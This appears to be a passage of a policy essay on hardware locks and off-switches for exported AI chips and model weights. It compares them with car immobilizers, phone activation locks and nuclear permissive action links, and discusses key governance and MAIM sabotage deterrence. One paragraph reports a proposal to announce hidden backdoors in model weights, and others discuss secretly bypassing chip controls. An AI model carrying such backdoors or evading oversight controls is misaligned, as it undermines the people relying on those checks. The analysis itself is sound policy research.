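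This argument is strongest for countries where the main worry is diversion. A chip sold to an honest company in Malaysia does little harm if it stops working soon after someone smuggles it out. The argument is weaker when the US government objects to the buyer. If it doesn't want a Chinese AI company to train better models, even a perfectly working license would only help that company do so. Petrie's design can turn a chip on or off but can't distinguish one use from another, although he expects a later firmware update could add finer controls.

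The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has published a more ambitious proposal. Companies would export chips in FlexHEG enclosures, along with AI models that run only on those chips. The enclosures could enforce rules such as a limit on the size of training runs. IFP argues that this would make it feasible to export AI chips broadly while protecting the models from theft.

IFP wants a three-year research program, costing about $30 million, to produce a working prototype and leave the finished product to industry. It thinks companies won't develop the technology in time by themselves, because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. IFP compares the idea to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove a car's mileage and so made buyers more willing to trust them. The essay's writer also worked on the FlexHEG reports, so the essay isn't an independent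 endorsement of that design.

IFP's plan treats chips and models as one package, but exporting locked models is riskier than exporting locked chips. Imagine 50 foreign sites with locked chips and a copy of the same frontier model, each with a 2% chance that someone breaks the lock within a year. If the risks are independent, about 2% of the chips end up unlocked, which an exporting government could probably accept. But there is a 64% chance that at least one site loses the model, and a thief needs only one copy. An exporter could reduce this risk by sending older models. By Raschka's measure, a six-month-old model may have little general ability that a thief couldn't download for free.

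Both proposals predict what governments and buyers would do, but neither Petrie nor IFP offers evidence that a lock has led to a sale. No government is publicly known to have lifted an export ban in return for an off-switch. The closest evidence is a US server maker's statement that it would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped its customers get export approval. This suggests that sellers will accept tracking in exchange for a license, but it isn't evidence of whether smugglers would rather buy legally. Phones and cars have had locks long enough to produce theft statistics, which for now are a better guide to how thieves respond than anything from the AI industry.

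## What locks did to the theft of phones, cars and other goods

Police and insurers were already counting thefts when cars and phones began to come with locks. The evidence is much better for cars, because researchers could compare cars that had a lock with similar ones that didn't.

### Engine immobilizers in the Netherlands

An electronic immobilizer stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Manufacturers began complying earlier, adding the device to each popular model at some point between 1995 and 1998. The timing depended mainly on the new rule, not on how often thieves took a particular model, so the rollout is a natural experiment.

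*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch records of every car stolen from 1995 to 2008 to compare cars built before and after the immobilizer became standard. It covered 24 models, from the small Suzuki Alto to the Mercedes E-class, and controlled for the model, the car's age and the calendar year. On average, thieves stole 3.89 of every thousand cars without the device each year and 1.87 of every thousand with it, a rate 52% lower.

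Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that an immobilizer cut a car's risk of theft by 72%, or by 46% after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. Both percentages look too high, because in their logarithmic model a coefficient of −0.72 means a fall of 51% and one of −0.46 means a fall of 37%. The journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a net fall of 40%.

Some thieves appear to have switched to older cars without the device. Thefts of these cars rose by about 30% (26% before the same correction), but the margin of error is wide enough that the true rise could be close to zero. Motorcycle thefts were already falling and kept falling, so there is no sign that car thieves switched to motorcycles.

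The device cost about €50. According to the journal version, 34 cars had to be fitted with one to prevent a single theft, at a total cost of €1,700. Van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the harm from a vehicle theft, so the rule prevented harm worth about three to seven times its cost.

The estimated effect was much larger for cheap cars than for expensive ones. With the same correction, the immobilizer roughly halved thefts of the two cheapest classes. Thefts of executive cars, such as the BMW 5-series, fell by an estimated 15%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Executive cars cost around €50,000, and before the rule thieves stole them about four times as often as the cheapest cars.

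This pattern makes sense if different kinds of thieves steal different cars. Someone who wants a joyride or a way home after a night out gains little from the theft, so even a lock that takes a little effort to break is enough to put them off. A professional with a buyer waiting can steal the key first or haul the car away on a truck. The thieves AI companies and governments worry about most are more like the professional.

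### How much credit the immobilizer deserves

Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, found a larger effect in the United States. General Motors began fitting immobilizers in 1986, starting with the models thieves liked best. Farrell compared these models with similar American cars that had no such device:

| Average thefts per 1,000 cars | 1983–1988 | 1992–1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
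| Models that received immobilizers | 9.53 | 2.09 | −78% |
| Similar models without them | 4.46 | 4.30 | −4% |

A change in thieves' taste is unlikely to explain such a sharp drop, although the protected models had started with twice the theft rate of the others and thieves might have lost some interest in them anyway. Farrell also found that thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rose as General Motors and Ford protected the cars most at risk of theft, which suggests that some thieves switched makes.

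Farrell regards the Dutch estimate as too low because the study left out sports and luxury cars, began when about a fifth of new cars already had immobilizers, and measured displacement while there were still plenty of unprotected cars to steal. These criticisms are fair, but Farrell also credits immobilizers with the entire long fall in car theft in several rich countries. A British government report, *Reducing criminal opportunity*, credits them with 25 to 50% of the British fall up to 2013. Farrell's comparison is convincing for the American models it covers, but it can't establish what caused three decades of decline in all those countries. Better door locks may also have helped, and Farrell recommends studying them.

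### How car thieves caught up

According to van Ours and Vollaard, thieves found the European immobilizers nearly impossible to defeat for roughly the first ten years. Then some learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Manufacturers kept improving the device, and Farrell counts six generations of British security standards between 1993 and 2014.

Keyless cars gave thieves a new way to steal. *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), a British government factsheet, reports that offenders manipulated the signal from a remote key in 36% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales in 2019–20. Auto Express, citing the same national survey, gives 58% for 2023–24 but only 14% for 2019. The method has become more common, but it is hard to tell how fast it spread because the earlier figures conflict.

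Gangs steal cars to order for buyers in countries such as Russia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, using equipment that often costs more than £20,000, according to The Sun Malaysia. That is too expensive for a joyrider, but a gang that used one £20,000 device on 100 cars would pay £200 per car.

The tools existed for years before many thieves used them. The criminal-justice writer Russell Webster summarizes a report that could not explain the delay but suggested that the tools' price and the need to plan ahead might have put off opportunists. If so, the lock left vehicle theft to better-organized criminals. Consistent with this account, *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK*, by Glantz, Williams and Greig, reports that police-recorded thefts rose 75% over a decade, after 20 years of decline.

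Despite the rise, the car theft rate in England and Wales in 2023 was still 86% below its 1992 peak, according to Farrell's figures. Britain has also turned to punishment through the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which bans electronic devices for stealing vehicles.

### A lock added after the sale

Hyundai and Kia were slow to adopt immobilizers in the United States. In 2015, only 26% of their model lines had them as standard, compared with 96% for other manufacturers. From 2021, videos on social media showed how to steal the cars without immobilizers, so thieves needed no special skill. At the peak, owners of the most vulnerable cars made more than 37 theft claims a year per thousand insured cars, while the average for all manufacturers stayed below three.

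Hyundai and Kia released an anti-theft software upgrade in February 2023. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compares cars that received the upgrade with eligible cars that had not, adjusting for differences in model, place and driver. Upgraded cars had 46% fewer theft claims, including claims for stolen parts and belongings, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car. Careful owners may have been more likely to get the upgrade, which could explain some of the difference.

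Vandalism claims were 50% higher for the upgraded cars. The institute suggests that thieves damaged cars they then failed to steal. Each upgraded car had a window sticker announcing the protection, so at least some thieves seem not to have noticed or believed the sticker.

Thefts of cars without the upgrade also fell, especially in late 2024. The institute thinks news of the upgrade may have discouraged thieves from trying any Hyundai or Kia. This is the most encouraging result here for deterrence, because thieves who can't tell which cars have the lock may leave them all alone.

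But the upgrade spread slowly. By December 2024, after almost two years, Hyundai had installed it in only 41% of the eligible cars in the institute's database, even though car owners want protection from thieves. Someone with smuggled chips would not want a firmware lock at all.

### Activation locks on phones

Apple introduced Activation Lock in autumn 2013, which ties an iPhone to its owner's account so that nobody can erase the phone and set it up again without the owner's password. Police in three cities soon reported large falls in theft. The 2014 figures below come from MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014) and the later ones from International Business Times.

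| City | Reported in June 2014 | Reported later |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | iPhone robberies down 38% | iPhone thefts down 40% |
| London | iPhone thefts down 24% | Smartphone thefts down 50% |
| New York | iPhone robberies down 19%, grand larcenies down 29% | iPhone thefts down 25% |

The falls happened in three cities at about the same time, which makes coincidence less likely. But these before-and-after comparisons don't separate the effect of the lock from police operations, publicity about theft or a decline that would have happened anyway. The categories also differ, and the later London figure covers smartphones of every make, not just iPhones. A study like the Dutch one would compare phones with and without the lock in the same city, month by month.

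The lock did not end the trade in stolen phones, whatever it achieved at first. Tahir (2025) reports that thieves took about 80,000 phones in London in 2024, and that police alleged a single network had sent up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China in a year. The Metropolitan Police told a parliamentary committee that by June 2025 two-thirds of thefts in London related to phones (BBC, *Apple and Google clash with police and MPs over phone thefts*).

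Phone companies and members of Parliament disagree about why locked phones are still worth stealing. The companies told a parliamentary committee that thieves mainly sell the phones for parts. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained that the companies had offered no evidence, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. The committee pointed to a police figure, reported by The Independent, that 78% of stolen devices later connected to networks overseas.

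That figure makes it unlikely that most stolen phones are immediately dismantled for parts, although a phone could connect briefly and still end up as parts. It doesn't show that anyone defeated Activation Lock, because it covers stolen devices in general, and a thief who snatches an unlocked phone may not face the same obstacles as one who gets a phone that is switched off.

Like the licensing of AI chips, the proposed remedies withhold something the device needs. Police wanted companies to block stolen phones by their unique serial number (IMEI). Apple's representative replied that this "might miss some of the problems". The committee wanted Apple, Google and Samsung to stop stolen phones from connecting to cloud accounts abroad, which would make the phones worth much less to a foreign buyer.

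Apple later made a worldwide change intended to stop people from reusing or reselling stolen phones, and Samsung and Google were working on changes too, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. Phone theft in Westminster had almost halved by the time of the announcement, but the police credit this to a crackdown with hundreds of arrests, so the drop is little evidence of what Apple's change did. Criminologists will also have trouble separating the effects of the crackdown and Apple's change in later figures.

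### Nuclear weapons

Car and phone thieves mostly want money, but a nuclear weapon might be taken by a state, an army unit or a terrorist group. A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to prevent anyone without the code from setting it off. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where an ally's troops or a rogue officer might have seized one. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

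Nobody is publicly known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon, but guards and the prospect of a violent response also deter thieves, so we can't know how much the locks on the weapons contributed. Perhaps the closest thing to a test was Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on its territory after 1991 while Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine had given up the warheads by 1996, but it received security assurances and compensation in return, so its decision doesn't show how much the locks mattered.

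A locked weapon still contains valuable nuclear material. A state with its own weapons engineers might be able to reuse this material without the code, so the lock may only delay it. The lock may be strong against a terrorist group, which would find reusing the material far harder.

### Chip-making machines in Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that both companies could disable these machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the article, which TechCentral republished, ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut them down remotely. The sources were anonymous, both companies declined to comment, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the shutdown.

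The machines would be hard to keep running even without a switch. Each costs more than €200 million, and ASML is the only manufacturer. The same sources said they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would leave its factories inoperable.

A 2021 paper in the *U.S. Army War College Quarterly* recommended threatening to destroy Taiwan's chip factories, to make the island costly for China to hold. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later compared destroying them to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany in 1940.

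The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* gives three reasons against the threat. China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips, so losing TSMC's factories would not stop an invasion. Talk of destroying them helps Chinese propaganda that the United States is an untrustworthy partner, and may weaken Taiwan's will to resist. The factories also depend on American and allied equipment, so Washington could make them useless to China by withholding support.

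The last two arguments favor denial over destruction. Withholding parts or switching off a machine does less lasting damage to an ally, which could restart production if it won the war. The first argument, however, counts against a remote switch as much as against a bomb. If Beijing would invade the island even without a chip industry there, locking the machines would not deter the war, though it might keep China from using them.

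It seems plausible that chips matter less to Beijing than sovereignty, but nobody outside its leadership can measure by how much. Chips might still affect the timing of an invasion, or whether an army takes care to capture the factories intact. A shutdown could influence those decisions even if it had no effect on the decision to invade.

### Comparing the cases with AI

The table compares these goods with AI chips and weights. The AI entries summarize the published designs and the thefts described earlier. Several of the other entries are rough judgments.

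| Stolen good | Main purpose | Value if the lock holds | Likely taker | Reach of one successful break | Could the user buy it legally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Own use or resale | Parts | Joyriders, organized gangs | Many cars with the same weakness | Yes |
| Phone | Resale | Parts, in disputed amounts | Street thieves who supply exporters | One phone, or many if the flaw is shared | Yes |
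| Nuclear weapon | Own use or threats | Nuclear material | States, rogue troops, terrorists | Secret | No |
| EUV machine | Own use | Parts, and a design to study | An invading state | Unknown | Not in China |
| AI chip | Own use or resale | Parts, and a design to study | Smugglers, companies, states | One chip or a whole generation, depending on the lock | Depends on the country and the chip |
| Model weights | Own use | Almost nothing while encrypted | Criminals, rivals, intelligence agencies | Every copy of the model | Usually access only |

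Car theft is the best guide to chip smuggling. Cars and chips both have a resale market, an organized trade across borders, and older versions without a lock. The immobilizer evidence suggests that a chip lock could prevent many diversions, mostly by people with little skill or money, and that the remaining smugglers would switch to older chips and look for an attack they could reuse. Switching to older chips should help smugglers less than switching to older cars helped thieves, because a generation of AI chips stops being useful at the frontier within about four years, whereas it took about 20 years for almost 90% of Dutch cars to have immobilizers.

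Phones suggest that a lock on chips has to work in the country where they end up, as an off-switch would.

Car and phone thefts are a poor guide to the theft of model weights. When immobilizers prevent 40% of car thefts, 40% of the would-be victims keep their cars, but a single unlocked copy of a model can supply every thief.

The theft figures also don't show whether locks turn thieves into customers. The Dutch study counted stolen cars, not purchases, and a teenager who gives up joyriding probably doesn't buy a car instead. The phone trade suggests that legal sales alone may not end demand for stolen goods. People in China can buy iPhones in shops, yet exporters still find it worthwhile to ship stolen ones there, presumably because they can undercut the shops.

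## Effects on the spread of AI and on rivalry between states

Governments have an interest in locks on AI beyond protecting owners from theft, because the locks affect which countries and groups get the technology. It can spread as uncontrolled copies of a model's weights, as chips that their holders can use freely, or as supervised access, where someone else can set conditions on the use or end it. Someone with an uncontrolled copy can remove its safeguards and keep it forever. Someone who queries a model over the internet, rents a GPU or runs a chip that needs licenses has supervised access.

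Locks should reduce the number of uncontrolled model copies and freely usable chips by making theft and smuggling less profitable. They may also increase supervised access, because owners are more willing to share what they can still control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an unusual form of this access, in which a country could send its model to another country's FlexHEG chips. The chips would run the model without releasing its weights or letting anyone remove its safeguards. The receiving country could use the model privately, and the sender could not take it back.

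*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes rewarding countries for good behavior with access to chips. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that met an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Locks built into the chips would come in a later phase, after a chip registry and random audits.

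Recent US policy has moved in the opposite direction. In November, the export-control agency BIS issued a rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies that rented chips abroad instead of smuggling them may now lose that option. In the earlier example, losing the option to rent cuts the buyer's surplus to zero, so a lock has to be stronger to prevent theft.

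### Models and chips without locks

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal one. The best open-weight models trail closed models by only a few months in general ability, so locking a closed model's weights mostly preserves a short lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Without some limit of this kind, locks on closed models can only delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

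Chips already sold without locks leave another gap. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips based on chipmakers' records, then recalling some of them to add FlexHEG hardware. They expect the census to find most of the chips, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority in a limited number of large data centers. But a government that wanted a secret data center could press companies under its control to falsify their records.

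Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming GPUs from locks on chips, even though the best ones are not dramatically weaker for AI than data-center chips. They think one buyer would struggle to secretly collect enough to train a frontier model. A small group could still use a few to run or adapt a model it already had, so the locks would do little to stop small-scale use of a leaked model.

### China's own chips

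China is the most important country that can make its own AI chips. Domestic chips held more than half of its AI chip market by July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that their share will reach 90%.

These shares can make China's output of computing power look larger than it is, because they have grown partly through Nvidia's retreat from the market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

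Huawei's chips are also slow to make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished processor. TSMC takes about three months with similar technology and gets substantially more working chips from each wafer.

Huawei's Ascend 960DT chip should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to the state-run *Global Times* (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, but it also expects the memory shortage to ease as 2030 approaches. Built-in FlexHEG hardware could hardly become standard in frontier AI before 2030. Locks on American chips may therefore become common just as China finds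 those chips easier to replace.

It is harder to establish whether fear of foreign control is speeding up Chinese production. In June 2026, China was drafting a five-year plan, worth about $295 billion, for a national network of AI data centers built with 80% homegrown technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). Fear of a remote shutdown could explain such a plan, but so could a desire to build up domestic industry or a belief that Washington would not sell China enough chips. The dispute over the H20 suggests that fear played some part, but it is ambiguous in the same way.

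Chinese developers seem less eager than their government to switch to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that for at least the next few years, they will still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. One reason is that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

Fear of an off-switch in American chips would mainly increase demand for Chinese chips, but a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output. The off-switch would therefore probably add little to Chinese production in the next year or two. Over a longer period, demand from buyers who had given up on American chips could give Chinese companies the confidence to build more memory factories.

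Locks might lose American chipmakers more customers in countries that can still choose between suppliers. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A buyer there might accept a slower chip if it came without an American off-switch. But Huawei may have few chips to export at first, and China could add its own off-switch.

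### Criminals, terrorists and states

A lock that cost, say, $20 million to break would stop most criminal groups and terrorist organizations but would hardly affect a large state's plans.

Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy around this difference. They would restrain powerful states with threats and keep "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, from obtaining AI. They call security against a superpower "implausible". It would take years of extreme effort, and companies might have to remove many of their foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and forcing them out would send their skills abroad.

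Hardware locks weaken this argument somewhat, because a company can tie a decryption key to a verified chip without dismissing anyone. But Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about employees who would publish a model because they believe AI should be free. Attested key release is least effective against an employee like this who can approve code.

Terrorists may not need to break the lock on a model if someone else breaks it and publishes the weights. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would also help the state's enemies. Hendrycks and colleagues consider public release potentially far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use a model to make a biological weapon. For keeping models from terrorists, a lock that reliably stops employees from leaking a model might be more useful than one that is harder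 for an intelligence agency to break.

Threats of punishment also work badly against such groups because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to respond to sanctions. A chip that only reports how it is used would do little to restrain them, but one that stops working without a license doesn't depend on their cooperation. Even so, no chip can reliably detect a user's intentions. For example, it can't distinguish a search for software flaws by someone who wants to fix them from a search by someone who wants to exploit them.

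Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies could announce hidden backdoors in their models' weights, whether or not the backdoors exist, to make thieves afraid to use stolen models. Bluffing would take little effort and might deter a cautious state. It could also alarm paying customers, who would have the same reason to worry about backdoors as Nvidia's customers have to worry about kill switches.

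Keeping AI from terrorists may be the easiest goal for rivals to share. The United States helped Russia secure nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither country wanted unknown parties to obtain them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards AI chips as carefully as nuclear material, China may do the same with its own chips.

### Who controls the keys

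Nvidia can already influence customers without an off-switch because they want to buy more chips. It reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). With an off-switch, whoever issued the licenses could also threaten to disable the chips a customer already had. A government with that power could use it against an ally in a trade dispute unrelated to AI.

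The usual remedy is to divide the power to issue licenses, and the result depends heavily on how many signatures a chip requires. The table compares a single issuer, Petrie's two-thirds rule (applied here to nine states), and Aarne and Petrie's suggestion that chips accept a license from any one of several major states.

| Signatures needed for a license | Who can shut down a chip | Main weakness |
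|---|---|---|
| One particular state | That state | It can abuse its power |
| Any six of nine | Any four states that refuse | A minority can cut off everyone else |
| Any one of nine | All nine, if they all refuse | One friendly state can license a smuggler's chips |

A system that protects honest owners from political pressure also makes it easier to keep smuggled chips running. The rule that any one state may sign seems best suited to an agreement among states that mainly fear each other, and worst suited to export controls.

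FlexHEG chips could also enforce shared rules, such as a ban on large training runs that have not passed safety checks. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring all the major participants to sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep using an outdated one. A smaller group could extend the current version, so that no single state could shut everything down by refusing to sign.

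If extending the rules took only one signature, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. Requiring more signatures would close this loophole, but it would also let a few states withhold theirs until the others met their demands.

Aarne and Petrie also consider voting, but doubt that major states would accept a system in which others could outvote them. If a new rule needed six of nine votes, a state would need four votes to block it alone. Their formula gives three, but the other six votes would still pass the rule.

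Sharing the keys achieves little if the chip contains a secret way around them. Aarne and Petrie therefore favor open designs that outside experts can examine, perhaps using existing projects such as OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. But publishing a design may not reveal every weakness, and they note long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two published encryption standards. A design that rivals develop together, with a stated reason for every choice, would be harder to sabotage unnoticed.

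If countries cannot work together, each bloc could supply its own security processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. Each bloc could also supply its own enclosure, with one fitted inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be bearable, giving the example of security rising from 5% to 10% of the system's cost.

Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, and would have a strong reason to make them hard to open. The same arrangement would not work for the security processors, because the maker could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict the other bloc's chips.

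These methods address the fear of secret control but do less about open control, since even a design with no hidden controls gives power to whoever signs the licenses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow some uses, such as small computing jobs or models the authorities have already approved as safe. They admit that this would be very hard to build into early versions.

### Threats of sabotage

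*Superintelligence Strategy* combines chip controls with a form of deterrence between superpowers that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this situation, because large data centers are hard to protect.

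*Superintelligence Strategy* ranks the possible responses to a rival's AI project on a ladder of escalation. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by the theft of model weights and covert interference with training, then open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and, at the top, wider hostilities. The paper recommends that rivals know the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

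The chip controls are meant to keep the number of actors small, because threats between governments are much less useful if an extremist group has a large stock of AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking every advanced chip, checking its location and requiring regular licenses. They expect these measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, though not perfectly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agrees that states will respond if a rival pulls ahead, but doubts that MAIM would be stable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) classifies sabotaging a specific AI project as deterrence by denial, and attacking anything beyond it as punishment.

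MIRI argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers watch training closely and can return to a saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects kept progressing, only more slowly. These exercises are a small sample, and the players' assumptions may have shaped the results.

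A delay may not deter a state that hopes for permanent dominance or fears that its rival will achieve it. To deter such a state, the other side would have to threaten targets outside AI, which is punishment rather than denial and carries a much greater risk of escalation. A lock on stolen weights avoids part of this problem because it works without anyone having to decide during a crisis to attack a nuclear power.

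The two sides also disagree about what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research as the trigger. MIRI considers this too late and too hard to observe from abroad, and would set the trigger earlier, when a country builds advanced chip factories or gathers large numbers of chips in data centers.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without a precise trigger. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke nuclear retaliation, and no one has taken down its power grid. They also argue that threats are useful even against a state determined to go ahead, because it would have to spend money on defenses instead of research. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weaker, since a state that expects a delay of only a year or two may still decide that the project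 is worth the risk.

### If stealing no longer works

A rival that can no longer use stolen models might turn to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of both disrupting its rivals and stealing their best models. On this view, theft lowers the risk of conflict because it lets a lagging state keep up without violence. Locks that make stolen models and chips useless remove this option, and most of the others left to the state are more dangerous.

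However, locking a model's weights doesn't protect the data center from attack, so the lagging state could still disrupt the project. It would therefore have less reason to be desperate than if it couldn't reach the data center either. Sabotage doesn't give the attacker a model, though, and it can reduce the attacker's own access to chips. If China attacked the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips, for example, Chinese companies would lose their supply of smuggled ones.

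A deal would give the lagging state something in return. The leading state could share a locked model, perhaps at a market price, on terms that prevented it from taking the model back. Each side could also hold license keys that the other side's chips needed. Aarne and Petrie compare this mutual veto to a less destructive version of MAIM, because a state that felt threatened could withhold licenses instead of bombing a data center. But few governments would let a rival switch off their chips, and a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could use the veto to disable everyone else's.

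Aarne and Petrie modeled a race between two states to see whether such agreements could last. They assumed that each state valued winning 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power and had up to a 75% chance of winning if it broke the agreement first. Under these assumptions, a 10% risk of catastrophe in a race could be enough to keep both states in the agreement.

Suppose a state values the present balance at 100, victory at 150, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −100. The values for defeat and catastrophe are invented. If breaking the agreement brings a 75% chance of victory and no risk of catastrophe, it is worth 112.5 on average, so the state breaks it. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, breaking it is worth about 91, so the state keeps the agreement. But if victory were worth 200, the risk would have to exceed 20% to deter the state. MIRI expects governments to see the stakes as enormous,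 which would make an agreement much harder to keep.

Stronger controls on chips don't necessarily make an agreement between states more stable. If the chips only report how they are used, both sides can stop complying as soon as one is caught cheating. But if the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the controls gains a head start while its rival's chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on reporting would probably last longer, provided it dealt with the dangers.

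The rival's third option is to rely on its own program. China is already doing this, and its best models are only months behind, although it remains short of chips. A domestic program needs nobody's permission, but it is slow and fairly visible, which gives other states time to react. If those states adopted MIRI's earlier triggers, building chip factories could itself provoke sabotage.

China seems most likely to continue its own program whether or not American companies lock their models, and to use distillation to make up for some of its shortage of chips. States without a chip industry have fewer options, and the US rule of November 2026 makes even rented computing power harder for some of them to get. Whether they prefer a deal to sabotage will depend largely on what the leading states offer.
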